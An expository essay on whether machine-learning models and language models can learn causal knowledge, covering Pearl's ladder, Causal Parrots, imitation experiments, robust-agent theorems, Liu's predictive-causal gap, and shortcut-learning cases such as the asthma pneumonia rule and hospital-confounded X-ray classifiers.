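Pearl used to apply the ladder's limits to machine learning in general. In 2018 he wrote that a system that optimised some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, would remain on the lowest level whatever its training objective.

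Pearl changed his mind after trying ChatGPT. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not taken into account that training text might itself contain causal information. The ladder's restrictions, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He tested ChatGPT with a story from the book he wrote with Mackenzie, in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT digressed at first, but after several prompts it gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway.

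Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that it would need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure, but reported no test of this in the interview. In spring 2024 he told Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, that language models copy causal models from texts, or mix them into a "salad of associations" when no text matches the question. He did not claim to know how the mixing works.

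In 2023, Pearl said that the restrictions had ceased to hold. He later told The Peterman Pod that language models do not violate the restrictions, because their input includes "world models authored by you and me" and so already contains information from the higher levels. The later account is more accurate. The theorem has no exception for text, but the premise that the data contain only correlations is false for language models.

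Pearl proposes a harder test, in which a system gets raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, can run some experiments, and must work out the causes without access to articles in which people have already done so. He doubts that language models would pass. The test would separate skill from borrowed conclusions, but human scientists also rely on their education, and Pearl himself says that people can learn a great deal about causes from books. He thinks people differ from language models because they are born with a causal template, which they update, and with the curiosity that makes a baby bang its toys to learn which ones make a noise.

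### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* develops the sceptical side of this view. Zečević and colleagues call text a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, and ask what happens if the observed data contain the assumptions needed for causal inference. Their main example is a cross-country correlation of 0.79 between chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes per head, which they attribute to national wealth.

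In their simplified version, Z, E₁ and E₂ are independent fair coin flips. A country is rich if Z = 1. It eats a lot of chocolate if both Z and E₁ are 1, and wins many prizes if both Z and E₂ are 1. A quarter of all countries win many prizes, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, the share with many prizes would still be a quarter.

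Someone with only the figures for chocolate and prizes could not infer this. They could if they also had a diagram with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, but none from chocolate to prizes. Reading the diagram is still observation, and it shows that the answer is a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call a causal model a "meta" model if its observed values include facts about another causal model. An encyclopedia is one source of such facts. If it often pairs questions about altitude and temperature with the right answers, the questions and answers correlate, and a model trained to predict the text will learn that correlation.

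The paper conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the training text contained the causal fact, and reproducing it minimised the training error. This would explain why models are sometimes wrong, since texts also contain false causal claims. According to the paper, a proof would require tracing the relevant facts in the training data and showing that reproducing them minimised the training error, and both steps are infeasible or at least extremely difficult.

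The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from older models. GPT-3 could follow chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" for up to five variables but began to fail at six, and it did worse when the order of the statements changed. When the prompt included worked examples, it answered every question in this set correctly. Zečević and colleagues argue that such examples give the model the reasoning it is supposed to produce itself.

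One result does not fit the conjecture well. With worked examples, GPT-4 also correctly answered every question about short chains of everyday events and of made-up things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". The model may have picked up the pattern of inference from its training text or from the examples, but applying it to made-up things takes more than reciting causal facts, since no encyclopedia contains facts about them. Under the four criteria for causal understanding, this is some evidence of inference, though of a very simple kind.

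The paper's abstract asserts that language models "cannot be causal", but elsewhere the paper counts a model as causal on a question if it can give the right answer about an intervention, wherever the knowledge came from. By that standard, a model that only repeats what it has read is causal on every such question it answers correctly. The objection to it must then be that its knowledge does not extend to new situations, which experiments can test.

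### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system trained only on records of someone else's experiments could carry out new ones. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and drew a new set of causal links for each round. An expert program first intervened on each variable in turn and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner, a neural network, trained only to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own until the test.

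In every training world, the researchers made sure that D had no effect on E, either directly or through other variables. In the test worlds, E depended mainly on D. The learner carried out its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it, earning rewards close to the best possible. A learner that had instead memorised which variables affect which during training would never have used D to raise E.

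To check whether a simpler method could explain the learner's success, the researchers also compared its choices with those of four alternatives. One repeated whichever action had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and another picked the intervention that had changed that variable most, reversing its direction if necessary. The other two relied on correlations, either between pairs of variables or after controlling for the rest. The learner's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of these. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each round, it also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, even in combinations it had not seen in training.

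This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the learner gathered its own experimental data during the test. A follow-up experiment confirmed that watching without intervening was not enough. The learner had passively learned a method for finding causes, which it then applied to causes that were absent from its training data. Pearl's explanation that language models copy other people's causal models does not cover this case, because no training example contained a link from D to E. A defender of that explanation could reply that the learner had copied something more general, the expert's procedure.

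Another experiment is directly relevant to A3. Researchers trained networks on objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. The rewarded object was always unique in all three, so it was impossible to tell from these data which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict short explanations in words, for example that an object was right because its shape was unique. These explanations resolved the ambiguity. When the researchers later separated the features, each of these networks chose the object that was unique in the feature its explanations had mentioned, such as shape or texture.

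Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described a similar game in words. The model could change the colour, shape or texture of an object, learn whether the result earned a reward, and later choose among objects that were each unique in a different respect. Its prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features mattered, while the test depended on the third. Chinchilla could still choose correctly, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well for the other two features.

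These were small worlds with few possible experiments and no causal loops, and the researchers say that active learning is often more effective. Imitation is also known to be unreliable when the expert knows something the learner cannot see, because the learner may copy the expert's confident actions without the knowledge that justified them. In the five-variable worlds, the learner could see how the expert found out what it knew. Much writing on the internet is less helpful because people often report what they decided but not how they knew. So the experiments refute the general claim that passive training cannot teach causal skills, but they do not show how much of this skill any particular model has learned from ordinary text.

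### Models that act during training

Training by reward departs from A2 in another way, because the model's data include the effects of its own interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore place reinforcement learning on the second level of the ladder and learning from fixed data on the first.

What a model can learn in this way depends on what it acts on. A chatbot trained on scores from a model of human preferences learns how changes to an answer affect the score. That is causal knowledge about the scorer, but it reveals little about what causes storms. If training instead runs the programs a model writes and rewards those that work, the model gets experimental evidence about programs.

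Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning is at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can discover from many games that one move wins more often than another. Without a causal model, he argued, it could infer nothing about a third move it had never tried, and it could not combine what it knew about two actions to predict the effect of doing both. Taken literally, the remark about untried moves is too strong, since chess programs regularly play well in positions that never came up in their training. But he is right that trials of single actions do not settle what a combination will do. If each of two drugs raises survival from 50% to 60% on its own, taking both could still save everyone or kill everyone.

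## Whether accurate prediction requires a model of causes

A model can predict well without knowing what causes what, as long as conditions stay the same. In the example of dogs and walking, someone who believed the wrong causal model would predict correctly until the council started giving people dogs. Several theorems show that anything that keeps performing well through enough changes of this kind must contain information about causes. In *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, Liu (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that training for prediction steers models away from the causes that matter.

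The idea that competence requires a model dates back at least to Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which is often cited as proof that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), who prove a more demanding theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the 1970 theorem proves much less, because the "model" could be trivial, such as a rule that takes the same action in every situation.

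### Regret and local interventions

In this theorem, an agent is anything that receives information, makes a decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A forecasting model is an agent whose decision is the forecast and whose score is higher when its error is smaller.

Regret, written δ, is the best possible average score minus the agent's average score. Suppose a model forecasts "storm" or "no storm" from the household barometer described earlier and scores one point for each correct forecast. If someone pushes the needle to low, storms still come on only 20 days in 100, so the best forecast is "no storm", which scores 0.8 on average. A model that still follows the needle will forecast "storm" and score 0.2 on average, which gives it a regret of 0.6.

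Pushing the needle is a local intervention, which changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Other examples are adding two degrees to every temperature and swapping "yes" and "no". Richens and Everitt use local interventions because they make sense whatever the causal structure is, whereas setting Y according to X would require assuming that Y does not cause X. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one of several local interventions is chosen at random.

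The agent receives a description of each change and must respond without retraining. Real systems often have to detect changes themselves, which is harder and therefore requires at least the same knowledge.

The theorem makes two main assumptions about the task. The first is that the decision does not affect anything in the environment that matters to the score. This holds for weather forecasts, which do not change the weather. The second is that the best policy depends on the environment. If one fixed decision were best under all conditions, an agent could succeed without any information about the environment.

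### How an agent's decisions reveal its causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the full causal model of everything that affects the score. This model specifies which variables affect which and with what probabilities, including variables the agent never observes. "Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a task where only an outcome's average matters and some variable changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average.

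The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, on the research site Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that an agent trying to keep the score high despite disturbances must account for how the score depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on back through the whole chain.

The proof turns this into a procedure for an observer who sees only the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent cannot see the barometer. It knows that someone has either held the air pressure low, with probability q, or prevented any storm, with probability 1 − q, but it does not know which. In this example, storms come on 80% of days with low pressure, and we can assume that holding the pressure low has the same effect. The forecast "storm" is then right with probability 0.8q, and "no storm" with probability 1 − 0.8q. The two are equal at q = 0.625, so an optimal agent switches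 from "no storm" to "storm" as q rises past that point.

The observer can reason backwards. If q* is the switching point, then

P(storm | do(pressure = low)) = 1 / (2q*) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

When an intervention makes "no storm" the better forecast, the observer mixes in a forced storm instead, and the same formula gives the probability of no storm.

| Intervention under study | Alternative in the mixture | Switching point q* | Inferred chance of a storm |
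|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the pressure low | Prevent a storm | 0.625 | 80% |
| Hold the pressure normal | Force a storm | 0.526 | 5% |
| Push the needle to low | Force a storm | 0.625 | 20% |
| Jam the needle at "fair" | Force a storm | 0.625 | 20% |

The chance of a storm changes with the pressure but not with the barometer needle. From this the observer has learned, without seeing any weather records, that pressure affects storms and needles do not. If the observer let the agent read the needle again and repeated the procedure, they could also find out that pressure moves the needle. The observer must know in advance which variables exist and how the scoring works.

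Few real agents are optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents with limited regret. An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so the observer's estimate of the 80% could be anywhere from 73% to 89%. In general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The observer can miss weak causal links, but any link whose estimates differ by more than the possible error is real. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

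Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The procedure had to identify which variable was the cause from an agent's decisions alone. When the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the procedure was still right in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not train these agents. They calculated the best decision from the true causal model and had the agent choose at random whenever the worse option stayed within the regret limit. The simulation therefore supports the recovery method, but it is not evidence that training produces agents with causal knowledge.

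### Competence under one set of conditions is not enough

The guarantee applies only to agents that perform well under local interventions on every variable in the environment, including mixtures of those interventions. Good performance on new data from the training conditions does not establish that a model meets this requirement. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that performs well under fewer kinds of intervention to contain some causal knowledge, but less than the full causal model.

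The theorem also does not show that training for prediction can produce such an agent. The training data may not be enough to identify the right causal model, so Richens and Everitt see causal discovery as an implicit part of adapting to new conditions. For example, a model that learns to predict a disease from symptoms needs to encode that diseases cause symptoms if it is to predict accurately when a new drug suppresses the symptoms.

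The theorem makes no assumption about training, so a model robust to a wide enough range of interventions would contain causal information even if its developers had trained it only to predict. A model that lacks this information must do badly under some intervention. Performance under interventions is therefore better evidence of whether a model has causal understanding than its training objective, which is the basis of Argument A.

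### Agents whose actions change the environment

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a robot moves things, and a chatbot's answer affects what the user types next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of an AI agent that controls a garden sprinkler and knows what month it is. The agent is rewarded if the grass is wet but penalized for using water, so it should run the sprinkler only when rain is unlikely. The 2024 theorem excludes this case because the agent's decision affects the grass, and the state of the grass affects the agent's score.

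The workshop proof requires the agent to be optimal under every intervention, not merely good. The observer must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. In the garden example, the observer would need to know at the start how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and could then recover how the month affects the rain. The proof therefore does not show that the agent knows the immediate effects of its own actions, although that might seem the most important causal knowledge for an agent to have.

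With those assumptions, the result extends the original to sequences of decisions in environments that the agent can only partly observe, and to several agents acting together. In the multi-agent case, one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model and work out the best policies for the rest.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent may also have to handle new goals in an environment that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an environment with finitely many states, such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it. The agent sees the complete state and chooses actions. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

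Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then pressing a switch. The number of sub-goals is the depth, n. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, the theorem states that an observer can recover it from the agent's choices with an error no greater than

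√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an agent always achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals of depth up to 101. If an action works half the time (P = 0.5), this probability can be estimated from the agent's choices to within 0.1. For goals of depth up to 10,001, the error would be at most 0.01. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate world model if its success rate on very long goals stays close enough to the best possible.

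In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random sequences of moves. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. But as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the world models recovered from them still fell, at roughly the rate the theorem would predict. In simple environments, competence on average may therefore be enough to recover a world model from an agent.

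Richens and colleagues prove, however, that even an optimal agent need not have a world model if it only pursues goals one step away, because its choices give no useful bounds on any transition probability. This result does not apply to a model trained to output the probabilities of the next state for each action, since those outputs are themselves a world model.

Such a world model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may leave out other causal relationships. Suppose each action available to the agent changes both the air pressure and the position of the barometer needle, or neither. The agent could then predict how both will change after each action without knowing which one affects the other. Coping with new goals therefore requires less causal knowledge than coping with interventions on the environment, such as someone jamming the needle.

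### Accurate knowledge of single transitions

A real agent may know some parts of its environment well and others hardly at all. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that follows a fixed rule will have a failure rate arbitrarily close to 100% on some goals if goals can be arbitrarily long. A guarantee based on the agent's worst performance therefore eventually becomes useless, so they examine one transition at a time.

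For example, an agent might face a door that opens on 74% of pushes. The agent will get nine pushes and must commit, with its first move, to getting either exactly r openings or exactly r + 1. When r is between 0 and 6, the larger number is more likely, so a good agent chooses it. When r is 7, exactly seven openings are more likely than eight, so the agent switches to the smaller number. The observer infers from this switch that the probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and takes the midpoint, 0.75, as the estimate. Giving the agent more pushes makes the interval narrower.

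When the failure rate is low, this gives much tighter limits than the earlier theorem. In experiments by Lu and colleagues with goals of depth 100, the older formula allowed an error of about 5.3 percentage points and the new one about 0.67. They also placed a key and a door in a maze at points where the agent had passed their test, and a pen and paper at points where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route but often got stuck in loops on the way to the paper.

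To certify that an agent knows a transition, the test by Lu and colleagues requires the examiner to already have the true probability, or a reliable estimate of it, to compare with the agent's choices. The test therefore cannot certify an agent's discoveries about an unknown mechanism. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent's choices alone then do not show whether it has wrong beliefs about the environment or plans badly.

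### Recoverable and explicit knowledge

The agent theorems show that robust agents contain causal knowledge in the sense that an observer with the right procedure can recover it from their decisions. Similarly, someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a complete set of tide tables for a harbour, even if the moon is not mentioned in them. The theorems do not show that the agent has a separate component for each cause, or that it uses a causal model to decide how to act. Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

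Blockhead is an imaginary machine that looks up every answer in a table. If the table listed the best forecast for every mixture of interventions, it would meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, and an observer could calculate the causal model from it. The table would still fail the structure criterion, because nothing inside it corresponds to the causes.

There are infinitely many mixtures, though, so no finite machine could list a separate answer for each. It would need to store something more compact, such as the switching points alone, and a single division converts these into the causal probabilities. Causal information in a real agent may therefore be easier to extract than the comparison with Blockhead suggests. Researchers have to look inside the agent to find out what form this information takes.

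Richens and Everitt conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", and they use "understanding" to mean learning a causal model of the system. Their theorem assumes an agent that meets a demanding form of the action criterion. The agent also meets much of the inference criterion, because it responds well to each change without practice, given only a description of it. Whether it meets the structure criterion remains open.

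Inferring an agent's knowledge from its behaviour can also underestimate what it knows. An agent with an accurate world model might plan badly and make poor decisions, and an observer who saw only those decisions would recover little of that model.

### The predictive-causal gap

Liu's argument begins with a system of two numbers that change over time. One is s, the "system", which the modeller cares about. The other is e, the "environment". At each step,

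s(t+1) = 0.05 s(t) − 0.90 e(t) + noise

e(t+1) = 0.98 e(t) + noise

with noise variances of 0.05 and 0.10. The four coefficients form the matrix A = [0.05, −0.90; 0, 0.98]. The model may keep only one number, a weighted combination of s and e whose squared weights add up to 1. It then predicts the next value of that combination from the present one. Its risk is the average squared error.

Keeping only s gives a risk of 0.174. The lowest possible risk, 0.074, comes from mixing s and e with weights of about 0.72 and 0.69, so a learner that minimises prediction error will not keep s alone. Liu calls the resulting loss of focus on s the predictive-causal gap. He argues that a larger model would not close the gap, because extra capacity only helps the learner reduce the same error.

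The calculation is correct, but the model with the lowest risk has hardly predicted anything. In this system, s tends to be high when e is low, so the two nearly cancel and their mixture barely varies. Similarly, a forecaster can easily predict the temperature of a deep cellar to within a degree by giving its average. Comparing each model's risk with the total variation in what it predicts gives a very different ranking.

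| What the model keeps | Risk | Share of the variation it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| s alone | 0.174 | 92% |
| e alone | 0.100 | 96% |
| The optimal mixture | 0.074 | 0.2% |

The example also fails to support part of the theorem as Liu states it in the main text, which is that every optimal combination gives more weight to e than to s. The combination in the example gives slightly more weight to s. The example does prove the formal version in the supplement, where Liu claims only that the best combination differs from s alone.

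Calling s the "causal" variable is also misleading. The coefficient −0.90 means that e strongly affects the next value of s, while s has little effect on its own future and none on e. In Liu's supplement, keeping almost only e predicts s about 3.5 times better than keeping s. If s were storms and e were air pressure, Liu's measure of causal fidelity would penalise a model for using the pressure. The result shows a preference for whatever is easiest to predict, including something that hardly changes, rather than a preference for correlations over causes. Whatever is easiest to predict may or may not be a cause.

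The gap also depends on limiting the model to one number. A model that could keep both s and e, and predicted both, would minimise its error by learning the matrix itself, including the −0.90 and the 0. These are the true causal effects in this system because the model observes every variable that matters, causes come before effects and the noise in the two variables is independent. Real data seldom meet all these conditions, but Liu's own example shows that training only to predict can reveal causes.

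### Liu's experiments with neural networks

Liu also trained neural networks on 539 versions of the two-variable system, five times each, for 2,695 runs. Causal fidelity here is the network's sensitivity to s as a share of its total sensitivity to s and e, so it is 1 if the network responds only to s and 0 if it responds only to e. The average was 0.49, with 2.5% of runs above 0.70 and 0.6% below 0.30. Most of these networks responded to both variables, although Liu writes in the abstract that the optimal model "tracks the environment rather than the system".

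The networks' prediction error was on average 99.3% lower than that of the best weighted combination. Liu describes no constraint that would stop a network from reducing its error by shrinking its output towards a constant. In the simpler model, the fixed length of the weights prevents this. If the networks did this, their fidelity scores would be weak evidence of what was useful for prediction.

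With more environment variables, the best combination gave s almost no weight. With 100 of them, its error was 92% lower than that of s alone. This fits the same explanation. When many other variables affect s, its past values predict its future values poorly, so a learner free to choose its target will choose something else.

In a last experiment, Liu used a nonlinear system to compare networks that had to predict both variables with networks that had to predict only s. By Liu's count, 55% of the first group responded more to the environment, against 24% of the second. Liu acknowledges in the supplement that the differences within each network were tiny. When the threshold was raised by 5%, only one of the 51 networks in the first group still counted as dominated by the environment, and none of the 49 in the second. When Liu then changed the behaviour of the environment, the typical error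 of the first group rose by 82%, while that of the second stayed the same. This is the strongest of the experimental results, but networks in the first group also had to predict the environment, whose noise Liu had doubled, so some of the increase may be unrelated to how they represented s.

Liu's work does support the narrower warning that, if developers let a model select what it predicts, low error does not show that the model has kept the information they care about.

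### Which models the theorems cover

| Result | Models it covers | What it establishes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Forecasters and others whose decisions do not affect the environment | Their decisions determine a causal model, at least approximately | Low regret under all mixtures of local interventions |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Agents whose actions affect the environment | Their decisions determine the remaining causal model | In the workshop version, optimal decisions and prior knowledge of the actions' direct effects |
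| Richens and colleagues | Agents that pursue many goals in a fully visible environment | Their decisions determine the effects of actions | A bounded failure rate on goals with several steps |
| Lu and colleagues | The same kind of agent, one transition at a time | Their decisions determine the probability of that transition | A low failure rate on special test goals, and a known true probability |
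| Liu | Learners that compress two or more variables into one number and predict that number | The best choice can differ from the variable of interest | The learner chooses its own prediction target |

The weather model AIFS fits Richens and Everitt's first assumption, since its forecasts do not affect the weather. But their theorem also requires low regret under interventions, and accuracy in ordinary conditions does not meet that requirement. Researchers can test some interventions by altering the atmospheric state the model starts from, but it has no input for specifying that someone is holding the pressure low for the next week. Liu's theorem does not cover AIFS either, because ECMWF decides which quantities the model must predict.

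A language model also has a fixed target, the next piece of text, although Liu argues that the same problem affects language models. Unlike AIFS, a language model can take a description of almost any intervention in words, so researchers could ask it the kind of question that Richens and Everitt's procedure requires. If it answered well across enough interventions on an environment, the theorem would guarantee that its answers contained a causal model of that environment, but not that the model understood causes in other environments.

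A chatbot that acts on the world through software tools affects what happens next, and it seldom sees the full state of its environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover systems whose decisions affect their environment, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues does not cover systems that see only part of it. Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper allows both conditions, but its proof requires optimal decisions, which no chatbot makes across all possible interventions. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect that such a chatbot has some causal knowledge wherever its performance stays good as conditions change, but they do not prove that it does.

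## Predictive models that relied on misleading correlations

Defenders of argument A often cite models that did well in tests for reasons unrelated to the causes that mattered. The best-known cases date from the 1990s to 2020 and involve specialised models for medical records, photographs and X-rays.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. They compared eight ways of fitting a model to predict whether a patient would die (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). The data covered 14,199 adults hospitalized at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. The data included 46 variables that an emergency doctor would typically know, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The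 researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. Of the 30% of patients that a model ranked as most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that learned readable if-then rules from a dataset of pneumonia patients. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Asthma patients in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. If a doctor had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, they would have missed the treatment that lowered it.

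Asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths, so this was not confounding. The model was right about P(death | asthma) under the hospitals' usual practice, but the doctors needed to know P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). None of the 46 variables recorded patients' treatment, and the data included nobody treated at home, so no method could have calculated this probability from the data without further assumptions.

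The researchers knew they were assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption, and Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warn about it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The assumption fails for patients with asthma. An experiment that sent patients home at random would have removed the need for it, but Cooper and colleagues considered such an experiment unethical.

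Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, although they report no direct check. The researchers could have corrected that pattern, but they worried about others that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing the weight on asthma.

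Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 patients. It calculates a risk score by adding separate contributions:

score = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each f_j is a curve for one variable, such as age, and each f_ij covers a pair of variables. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, and doctors can inspect each curve separately. It again learned the asthma pattern, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw any curve, but deleting the asthma curve only removes a misleading number. Estimating the true risk for an asthma patient at home still requires medical knowledge.

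### Umbrellas and rain dances

A correlation is enough for some decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs to know whether it will rain, with someone deciding whether to hold a rain dance, who needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If D is the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and Π the payoff, the effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

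dΠ/dD = ∂Π/∂D + (∂Π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂D)

The term ∂Π/∂D is the value of the decision given the weather, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The other term is the value of any change the decision makes to the weather, so it requires the causal effect ∂Y/∂D. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and a forecast is enough. For the rain dance, ∂Π/∂D reflects only the downside of dancing, and any benefit depends on the causal effect. Even the umbrella decision relies on knowing that umbrellas keep people dry, but the person already has this causal knowledge.

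Doctors deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home need to know how that decision would affect the patient's risk of death. An insurer estimating how many pneumonia patients will die under the usual care only needs a forecast. Caruana (2022) therefore argued in a lecture that the original pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

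Forecasts can also help doctors. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* (Broadbent and Grote, 2022) discusses a model from the AI company DeepMind that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. A doctor who receives a warning can examine the patient and use existing medical knowledge to choose a treatment. Broadbent and Grote also question whether predicting the result of a public health intervention always requires causal knowledge, and they recommend that researchers cautiously try to do it without. They are right that causal inference is itself a kind of prediction, about what would happen if someone changed something, but the causal hierarchy theorem limits this kind of prediction.

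A decision that needs only a forecast can still go wrong if the data leave out some of the people it concerns. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges' decisions about whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. They estimate that using a model's predictions could reduce crime. However, the records show only whether released defendants committed crimes while awaiting trial, so the researchers had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released, much as the Pittsburgh researchers had to make an assumption about patients at home.

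### The horse classifier and the source tag

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions, such as real use. Standard tests often miss shortcuts because the test data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same misleading correlations. Testing under distribution shift, where those correlations change or disappear, can expose shortcuts.

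Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined classifiers trained on a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. One classifier, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors, recognised horses well in test photographs. The researchers computed heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to its output. For some horse photographs, the heatmap mainly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a previously unnoticed tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

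The researchers then cut out the tag, and the classifier could no longer recognise the horse. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it.

A neural network trained on the same collection focused on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the researchers removed the tag. But it used a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes, the padding at the edges of the photographs. The researchers had added this padding because the network needed square images, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. They missed this shortcut when they looked through the heatmaps themselves, and found it only with a method that sorts heatmaps into groups automatically.

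### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

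A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It did no better on new X-rays from either training hospital alone, with AUCs of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined AUC was inflated because the network could score well by rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than the NIH patients. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

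Another network, trained to recognise which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its hospital. The hospital was a confounder, related both to the look of the image and to how likely the patient was to have pneumonia.

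Zech and colleagues tested whether this caused the poor results elsewhere by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
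| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

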